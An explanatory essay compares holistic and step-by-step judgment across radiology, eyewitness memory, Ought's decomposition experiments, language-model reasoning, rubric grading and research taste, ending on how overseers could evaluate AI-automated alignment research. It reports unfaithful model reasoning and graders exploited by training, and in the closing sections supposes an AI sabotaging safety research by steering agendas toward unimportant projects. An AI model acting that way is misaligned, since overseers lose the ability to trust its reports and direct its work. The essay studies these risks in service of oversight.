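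A full reading is much more accurate than a glimpse. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9, or about 83% correct, for radiologists who could study mammograms freely. To test whether extra time alone makes the difference, they told 11 radiologists to take as long as they liked but to report only a first impression. These radiologists did no better or worse overall than 16 others who had half a second. The test is rough because the groups saw partly different images, but it suggests that the gain comes from searching the image rather than just looking at it for longer.

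Glimpses alone would make a poor screening test. About three in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. At 72% accuracy for both sick and healthy women, a glimpse would catch about two of the three and recall about 280 women without cancer. It may still be useful alongside a careful reading. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms taken before doctors found the women's cancer, and the radiologists sensed something wrong even in some with no visible sign of it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* (2021), which used 60 difficult cases, concludes that the first impression adds to what people or machines find through detailed inspection.

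The signal may not stay tacit for long. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) reports that computer measurements of the whole image can predict which mammograms will strike radiologists as abnormal at first glance. A formula could then combine the predicted impression with the results of a step-by-step search, as Einhorn's formula combined the features of a biopsy.

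### Describing a face and then recognising it

Putting a perception into words can make it less accurate, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

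The effect is real but usually smaller than that. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) describes two large repeats of the experiment. In the first, people who wrote a description of the robber right after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who had not described him. In the second, people who waited 20 minutes before writing were 16 points less likely. The first repeat was run in 31 laboratories and the second in 22 of those, according to the Association for Psychological Science's announcement, *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*.

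But the robber was in every line-up, so describing him might only have made people more reluctant to choose anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, added line-ups without him. Describing the robber immediately made no significant difference to how well people could tell him from innocent men, but describing him after 20 minutes made them worse at it. *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect* (2015) also measured memory separately from caution, and found that people who gave no description remembered the face better than those who gave an ordinary description.

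Wilson and colleagues suggest that the delay matters because it changes what people write. Later descriptions contained more generic features and fewer that would single the robber out. The chick-sexing sheet, by contrast, named the one feature that mattered, and it made novices more accurate. Putting a judgment into words seems to reduce accuracy when a vague summary replaces a detailed memory. Overseers who want both an expert's verdict and the reasons for it can reduce this risk by asking for the verdict first. It is unclear how large the risk is for experts, since these experiments used ordinary people and the same video of one robber.

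### Ought's relay experiment

In these studies, one person does most of the work of each judgment. Ought tried dividing that work among people. Its relay programming experiment tested whether strangers could solve mathematical programming puzzles in short turns. One of the simpler puzzles was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier players' notes and code, and to make some progress before handing over to the next player.

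Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Ought expected one person working alone to need 20 to 90. But the time was spread unevenly. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone.

The details of the relays are more informative than the total. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same player got furthest when somebody had already separated out a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. On the problem with the longest relay, 41 players passed on one wrong line of code without fixing it. Finding such a mistake requires understanding both the problem and the program,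 and ten minutes was not enough time for that.

Relay players could at least see everything their predecessors had written. Workers in a tree of isolated workspaces would see only part of the earlier work, though they would also have less to read.

### Judging arguments about film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested a tree of separate judgments on claims about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee acting as the expert read a whole review and made a claim about it. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument.

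The judges had not read the review, and each judged one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the tree counted as valid only if every step passed. The 49 trees had about four steps each, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including those on simpler versions of the trees.

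| What judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted. With the full trees, judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Without any evidence, people were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

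The figures in the table overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results. For the full trees, Ought took a value close to the lowest estimate anyone gave for each step and accepted the step if that value was above 23%. A more natural-looking rule, which took the 25th percentile and required at least 50%, had an accuracy of 59% and a precision of 60%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so small changes to the rule made a large difference. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims was better than showing the quotations alone.

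Requiring every step to pass explains much of the low recall. If the steps were independent, judges who passed each sound step 81% of the time would accept only about 43% of sound four-step arguments. Looser rules would accept more true claims, but also more false ones.

Some of the mistakes came from the split itself. One review describes a series of small cruelties that a woman called Ruth suffers, such as a stranger in a bar giving away a plot twist in the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. An expert who read the paragraph could be sure that the review was positive and still have nothing short to quote. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 cases in which judges wrongly rejected a true claim under the second rule.

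Quotations could also mislead. One false claim was that a film's activists were at high school. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, but none was short enough to quote by itself. A reader might think a false claim more than 60% likely given the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

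A quotation also cannot show that something is missing. In another tree, the subclaims established that a reviewer valued a film's politics and was glad the film had spread despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its political statement had spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. Judges did not notice that the main claim didn't follow from the subclaims, and the second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims, which would have fixed this case. It also hoped that larger trees would capture evidence like the paragraph about Ruth, but did not test this.

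The experiment measured how closely people who saw only pieces of a review could match the verdict of an expert who had read all of it. Ought treated the experts' verdicts as the truth. The experiment cannot show that judging in steps is less accurate than judging the whole, because nobody asked the same judges to read the whole review. Ought's employees had also designed the claims to suit small trees, so the match might be worse with claims that other people chose.

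### Splitting questions for a language model

Language models make some of these comparisons easier, because researchers can give the same model the same question in several ways. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues did this with an early version of Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. They had the model answer immediately, write out its reasoning first, or break the question into subquestions: what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. The model answered the subquestions either together in one context or each in a separate context that left out the original question.

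The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning and measured how often the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning. They also added misleading features to the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

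| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake | Accuracy lost to misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, after examples | 79.7% | – | 10.5 points |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Full separation lowered accuracy by about four points and made the reasoning considerably more faithful. The middle method, writing subquestions in a single context, made the model depend much more on its reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy. But it didn't protect the model from misleading features. Only answering each subquestion without seeing those features did that, and Christiano had proposed isolating workers for much the same reason.

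The effect of answering subquestions separately varied with the type of question. On questions that required linking several facts, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 77.0% for answering immediately. On elementary science questions, it was 85.7%, compared with 88.0%. The model had already learned most of the science, and splitting the question created more chances for error.

The model was weak by 2026 standards, and leading models in 2026 also train extensively on written reasoning, so the size of the trade-off has probably changed. The reason for it has not changed, because hiding the original question from whoever answers a subquestion will always remove both distractions and useful context.

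### When written reasoning makes models less accurate

Verbal overshadowing has a counterpart in language models. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks where people do worse when they think aloud. In one task, the model sees strings of letters generated by hidden rules, then judges whether new strings fit those rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned in writing, scored about 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did when it answered directly. Those are different models, but written reasoning also lowered scores when the researchers compared the same model with and without it. It made models worse at matching faces too. On other tasks where thinking aloud hurts people's performance, written reasoning didn't hurt the models', so what is hard for people to put into words is only a rough guide to what is hard for models.

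Another 2024 paper, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, reviewed more than 100 papers and found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On a broad test of academic knowledge, models did almost as well without it unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

Newer models still sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant when the literal meaning was misleading. But on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, a model's first answer was right and it switched to a wrong one after thinking further.

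Question difficulty may explain part of this pattern, because models write more when a question is hard. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested whether models can work out what other people believe, found that longer reasoning went with wrong answers. But limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of the errors. Models also tended to look at the answer options and reason backwards to justify one. They did better when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to an option. An overseer who read one of these backward arguments would see steps that had little to do with how the model chose its answer.

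*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that explains the rise and fall by errors that build up from step to step. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model splits a problem into n steps and has a chance of a/n² + b of getting each one wrong. The first term shrinks as the steps get easier, while b is the chance of a slip on even the easiest step. The chance of getting every step right is then roughly

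e^−(a/n + bn),

which is highest when n = √(a/b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the model succeeds 49% of the time in one step, 87% in seven and 60% in fifty. A stronger model, with a = 0.1, does best with about three steps. This matches another of Wu and colleagues' findings, that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models improve. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself puts the errors down to limits on how much a model can attend to at once. On either account, steps that are too small can be as harmful as steps that are too large.

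Reasoning can also go wrong before a model has gathered any evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model coordinating other models that tried to do a calculation in its written reasoning and never ran the program that would have got it right. In another case, it concluded that it could not access a document and did not try to open it. Without written reasoning, the same model called the tool directly and succeeded.

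*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. ChatGPT models solved most of these puzzles even when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, though written reasoning helped them solve more. Such tests are harder to run on recent models. According to the survey of reasoning models, some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, so a comparison "without reasoning" may still include some reasoning.

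As models get better at answering directly, overseers can learn less from their written reasoning. Overseers can still require a model to write out its steps, but a model that doesn't need the steps may write them without using them to reach its answer, as the early Claude often did.

### Checklists against overall scores

The same choice comes up when one model grades another's work. The grader can give an answer one overall score, or it can mark each item on a checklist, also called a rubric, separately. An item for a medical answer might be whether it tells the patient to seek help if a fever lasts more than three days.

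Checklists seem to help somewhat. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues had a model turn each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions and grade answers against it. The model's verdicts agreed exactly with people's preferences 52.2% of the time, up from 46.4% when it scored answers directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on scores from graders with checklists, and these models did better on medical questions than ones trained on simple overall scores. The models did at least as well when graders saw the whole checklist and chose a single score as when separate marks were added up.

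This is compatible with Einhorn's result, in which a formula combined the doctors' observations far better than the doctors did. Einhorn could fit his formula to survival times, while the weights on a checklist are usually somebody's guess, and a serious error can matter more than its weight allows. If an otherwise excellent answer recommends a fatal dose, adding up the marks may still give it nine out of ten, while a grader that considers the whole answer can fail it. In both studies, most of the value probably came from knowing what to look for, the part Dawes assigned to experts.

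A checklist is also easier for a model to exploit when the model is trained against it, because the training rewards satisfying the listed items and nothing else. Adding an overall score gives the grader a chance to notice when an answer meets every criterion and is still bad.

### Which tasks suit steps

People can often predict whether steps will help from how the parts of a task combine. Steps work well when each part contributes almost independently of the others, as in the sums that predicted students' success, or when a known rule combines the parts exactly, as in arithmetic. They work badly when one part changes the meaning of another, as the rest of the review changed the meaning of "kids". A simple test for this is to show people a part alone and then in context. If their answers often change, splitting the task removes information they need to judge the part.

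Accuracy also depends on whether the evidence fits into the messages that workers can send. A worker can pass on a complete prime-testing program, but a 200-character quotation could not convey the effect of a paragraph about Ruth. Letting workers send ratings, pictures or longer extracts can help, as it might with patches of a mammogram. Finally, workers have to be reliable enough at each step to make up for the greater number of steps. Experts' overall judgment is harder to improve on where they get quick, clear feedback, as chess players do and admissions committees do not.

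Most of the published comparisons tested the two methods under different conditions. Formulas had outcome data that clinicians lacked, and a glimpse lasted half a second while a full reading had no time limit. In Ought's test, employees who knew the experiment's purpose read the whole review, while outside participants judged the steps. A fairer test would draw both groups from the same pool and give them the same total time. Each of Ought's full trees took about 32 judgments. A review of 5,000 characters takes perhaps four minutes to read, so if a judgment takes one minute, the same total time would allow about eight people to read the whole review and vote.

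## Research taste, where results are slow and hard to check

Ought could score its judges as soon as they answered, because someone had already read the film review. A researcher who chooses a project may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and may never learn whether a rejected project would have been better. This makes research taste one of the hardest kinds of tacit competence to check. This difficulty matters for oversight because some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making AI safe.

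### Four judgments within taste

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, described taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he separated taste from technique, such as programming skill, and thought taste was probably the hardest to develop. Researchers also need good judgment during a project. Taste in this wider sense includes at least four judgments that people could in principle test.

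| Judgment | What would test it | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem matters | Seeing whether later work builds on the answer | Years |
| Which idea will work | Carrying it out and measuring the result | Months |
| What a result means | Running an experiment on which the rival explanations disagree | Days to months |
| When to stop | Having someone else continue the abandoned project | Months, and people rarely try |

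Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises replace this with feedback that is faster but less reliable. In one, a researcher lists some ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they disagree about. In another, the researcher sees what happens when somebody else tries an idea the researcher also had.

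A mentor's ratings can pass on taste that the mentor could not put into words, much as visits did for the laser builders, but they also pass on the mentor's mistakes. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who blamed most of his research errors on listening to criticism from respected mentors. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

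*My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024) is a frank record of one researcher's taste. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, listed every idea that had seemed good enough for a paper at the time and added comments in hindsight. He had pursued only about one in five, and the file led to nearly ten papers. One of these, on breaking systems that detect manipulated inputs, became his fifth most cited.

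He also turned down ideas that proved important. In 2017 he considered training a network with a "backdoor", which makes it misclassify chosen inputs while it behaves normally on others, but decided that this probably wouldn't be interesting. Another group did it later that year. He also built a defence that worked better than the best existing ones, but never published it because he didn't think it was good enough, and he now thinks that judgement was probably wrong. Carlini could recognise his mistake about backdoors because someone else did the work, but most rejected ideas leave no such evidence.

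### When an intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

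1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if the expert cannot name them.
2. The expert has had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers later identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader who relies on public information does not meet the first condition, however long they practise, because a stock's price already reflects any cue that reliably predicts it.

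An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. A researcher's excitement about an idea may be equally weak evidence that the idea is good.

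Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, similar positions recur, and a game usually ends within hours. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play.

Radiology meets the first condition better than the second. Tumours change tissue in fairly consistent ways, and radiologists can pick up some of the signs in half a second. But they may not learn of a missed cancer for years, and a radiologist who reads 5,000 women's screening mammograms a year sees only about 15 cancers. Radiologists can get faster feedback by practising on old scans with known outcomes.

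Research meets both conditions less well. It has some regularities, since a method that works on one problem often works on similar ones. But Carlini points out that a bad idea can become a good one within a few years as techniques improve, so old lessons can stop applying. The argument about stocks also partly applies, because if everyone in a field knew which cue identified a good project, somebody would probably have done that project already. Feedback arrives only a few times a year, and a good idea can fail because of a programming error.

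People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, which seemed to confirm his hunches. A senior researcher can make a milder version of this mistake by giving a favourite project the best students and the most computing time, then taking its success as proof of good taste.

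Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have real expertise in only some parts of their job. Researchers should get better at interpreting experiments, where a follow-up may take a day, than at choosing a field to spend ten years in. Training in the right rules doesn't guarantee good intuition. In a study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in 1969, experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, chose poor sample sizes for experiments when they relied on intuition, even though they knew how to calculate them.

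### How long a track record takes

We can also use the rules those statisticians neglected to work out how long it takes to distinguish taste from luck. Suppose half of all new ideas beat the existing method, and a judge predicts which ones will. A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. A judge with some taste might be right 60% of the time, which would be useful to anyone deciding what to fund.

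Ten predictions are too few to reliably distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from a guesser who is right half the time. The guesser gets six or more right 38% of the time, and the judge gets five or fewer right 37% of the time. After n predictions, the guesser averages n/2 correct answers with a standard deviation of √n/2, while the judge averages 0.6n. The gap between the averages is 0.1n, which grows faster than the standard deviation, so a long enough record will separate them.

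With 160 predictions, the guesser averages 80 correct with a standard deviation of about 6.3, and the better judge averages 96. If the pass mark is 91, a guesser passes about 5% of the time and the better judge about 81%. A field with many researchers will therefore contain some whose excellent records are due to luck.

If each result takes a year and the judge follows one project at a time, the test lasts 160 years. A laboratory could run all 160 projects in the same year, but at 100 hours each they would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. A much shorter test can detect outstanding taste. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, 18 predictions with a pass mark of 13 make a slightly better test than the one above.

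### How well experts judge research

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 43 of them (26%). Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

These figures make the committees look more consistent than they were, because both rejected most submissions and would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on only 37.5% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its reviews.

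Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If that holds more widely, overseers should trust expert taste more for rejecting projects than for choosing the best ones.

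Judging a research proposal is harder than reviewing a conference paper, because there are no results to read. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang showed this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Then 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

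So the reviewers had liked things about the model's proposals that did not hold up once someone carried out the research. If developers train an AI to write proposals that reviewers rate highly, they may get more proposals that appeal to reviewers but disappoint when carried out.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 45 pairs of ideas from papers on language processing and asked experts to predict which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were in, averaged 60%.

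Individual experts agreed with the majority on 75% of their answers. This is weak evidence that they share a sense of what works, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

Nine minutes with a summary is not a fair test of someone who has thought about a problem for months. The test also had only 45 pairs, and a group whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about 9% of the time. The result is still a reason not to assume that experience in a field brings good judgment about which ideas will work.

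### Models that predict which idea will work

Wen and colleagues also trained a model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it consult summaries of older papers. They showed it each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as right only if it chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, a judge choosing at random scores 50% if it keeps its first choice when the order is switched and 25% if it guesses again.

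The model got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4%), while the experts got 22. That gap is too small to rule out luck, but the model also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which luck cannot explain. Each pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A model could do well just by picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that their own new method won, but this model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won.

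When the model searched older papers, it could break a new idea into components and look for what researchers had found about each. This raised the untrained model's accuracy from 42% to 53% on a sample of 600 pairs. Training on outcomes helped far more. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own written arguments for the right answers, it scored about 48%. Neither the literature search nor the written arguments supplied what the model learned from 6,000 outcomes, and Wen and colleagues call the trained system a black box.

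A much smaller model can learn to do this too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Scored by the same rule, it was right 77.1% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Versions trained to reason in writing first scored between 69% and 73%.

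On tasks outside language processing, such as predicting the properties of molecules, the version that answered directly fell to 45.7% and no other version reached 50%, so a good record in one field is weak evidence about performance in another. Scores fell less on Wen and colleagues' test, which covers several areas of AI. The direct version scored 63.4% on that test, and the best reasoning version scored 67.5%.

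The models' written reasons were often worthless. During training, one version stopped giving any. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before its verdict, and it still scored 72.7%. The version that did best on both outside tests often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Another version wrote coherent arguments, but their coherence does not show that they led to the verdict. An overseer who judged these models by their reasons would have learned little about how good their predictions were.

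Most of these tests used published work, but Wen and colleagues also tried their system on unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for the study by Si and colleagues. In 33 comparisons between one of these ideas and an existing method, the system was right 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A model that had learned only how often new ideas fail might also do better than random guessing.

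Choosing between two ideas is also easier than coming up with a good one and seeing it through. Wen and colleagues describe a 2025 project in which an AI system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The project started from 256 candidate papers. Because language models are often unreliable judges, the researchers still had to choose by hand which three to submit, and the workshop accepted one.

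### Models trained on citations

Whether a problem matters is harder to score than whether a method works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a proxy. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper had many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training examples.

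The model had learned more than one field's habits or the names of famous laboratories. Versions trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers, and training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor. The main model could also predict which of two conference submissions had received better review scores.

These measures all depend on what other researchers thought of a paper, and researchers can misjudge its value. Many may cite a paper whose popular claim is wrong, while work on an important safety problem may get few citations because hardly anyone else studies it. Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers go unnoticed for years. A model trained this way learns the research community's taste, including its misjudgments.

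They then trained another model to propose ideas, using one of these models as the judge. A panel of three other language models preferred the new model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the panel's preference is weak evidence that they would work, since Si and colleagues found that a model's ideas lost their lead once people tried them.

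### What overseers can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, asks whether people could evaluate such research well enough to let AI systems do it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks the answer depends on how people can check the work:

- Sometimes there is a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.
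- Most experimental science is less clear-cut, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was informative and what to try next. But experiments and mathematics have let scientists settle a great many questions.
- Conceptual research has neither kind of check when people need to judge it. Carlsmith's examples include overall safety strategies and the original papers on amplification and debate. People can only think about such work and argue, as they do in philosophy, and they often go on disagreeing.

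Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment, even though both were honest. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first. The automated researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on debate and other aids to evaluation, and study how models trained on checkable tasks behave on tasks that nobody can check. With better tools, people might be able to evaluate conceptual work too.

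Some critics reply that making a superintelligent system safe requires a deep understanding of minds and values, which experiments will not provide. Carlsmith agrees that such understanding is probably necessary, but points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance that people could test by its predictions. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that are as good at alignment research as the best humans without relying on major ideas that nobody can test.

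Research taste raises a different objection, because an experiment can show that a claim is true without showing that the question deserved a year's work. An AI could therefore produce a thousand sound experiments that barely matter. Science has a good record of eventually finding out which claims are true, but the NeurIPS committees disagreed about papers in a largely experimental field, even with the results in front of them. Carlsmith recognises that evaluators have to judge taste and priorities as well as results. He could also answer that cheap AI labour makes poor choices less wasteful. This helps when the experiments are cheap too, but some need a lot of computing power.

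The problem gets worse if an AI is trying to slow safety research down. Carlsmith concedes that scientists have rarely had to evaluate work by colleagues trying to sabotage it. He thinks experiments would limit what a saboteur could get away with, and they probably would make false results harder to pass off. But a saboteur with influence over the agenda could slow research without false results, by recommending respectable but unimportant projects. Human reviewers often disagree about what is important, so they would struggle to tell this from ordinary bad taste.

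Splitting up the evaluation would not solve this. Carlsmith doubts that people can evaluate a paper by judging its paragraphs one at a time. Suppose an AI proposes spending three months testing whether a lie detector built for one language model also works on another. Workers can check that the data exist, that nobody has done the study, that the sample is large enough and that the budget covers it. The proposal could pass every check and still be a waste of time if developers would build a new detector for each model anyway.

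Overseers could catch this case by asking of every proposal what anyone would do differently if the study succeeded. That question makes some of taste explicit, but someone still has to compare the answer with those for 50 other proposals, which requires a view of the whole field. If "importance" were added to a checklist, whoever marked that item would have to make the same comparison.

The alternative is to accept an AI's taste as a whole, based on its track record. A track record is easier to build for a model than for a person, because a model can make thousands of predictions about past research in a short time. It is harder to find past research that resembles the decisions ahead. Wen and Mule used comparisons that benchmarks had settled, whereas alignment is a young field with few finished projects whose value everyone agrees on.

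Developers could build a more relevant record by having the AI commit to predictions before projects start. They would also need to carry out a random sample of the ideas it rated poorly. Otherwise, they would learn of its mistaken rejections only when someone else did the work, as Carlini did. A laboratory that ran 200 short projects a year and reserved 20 of them for these low-rated ideas would need eight years to collect 160 results, and would probably have replaced the model many times by then. Within weeks, overseers could check 160 predictions about what the next experiment will show, so they could hand over that kind of judgment much sooner than the choice of what to work on.
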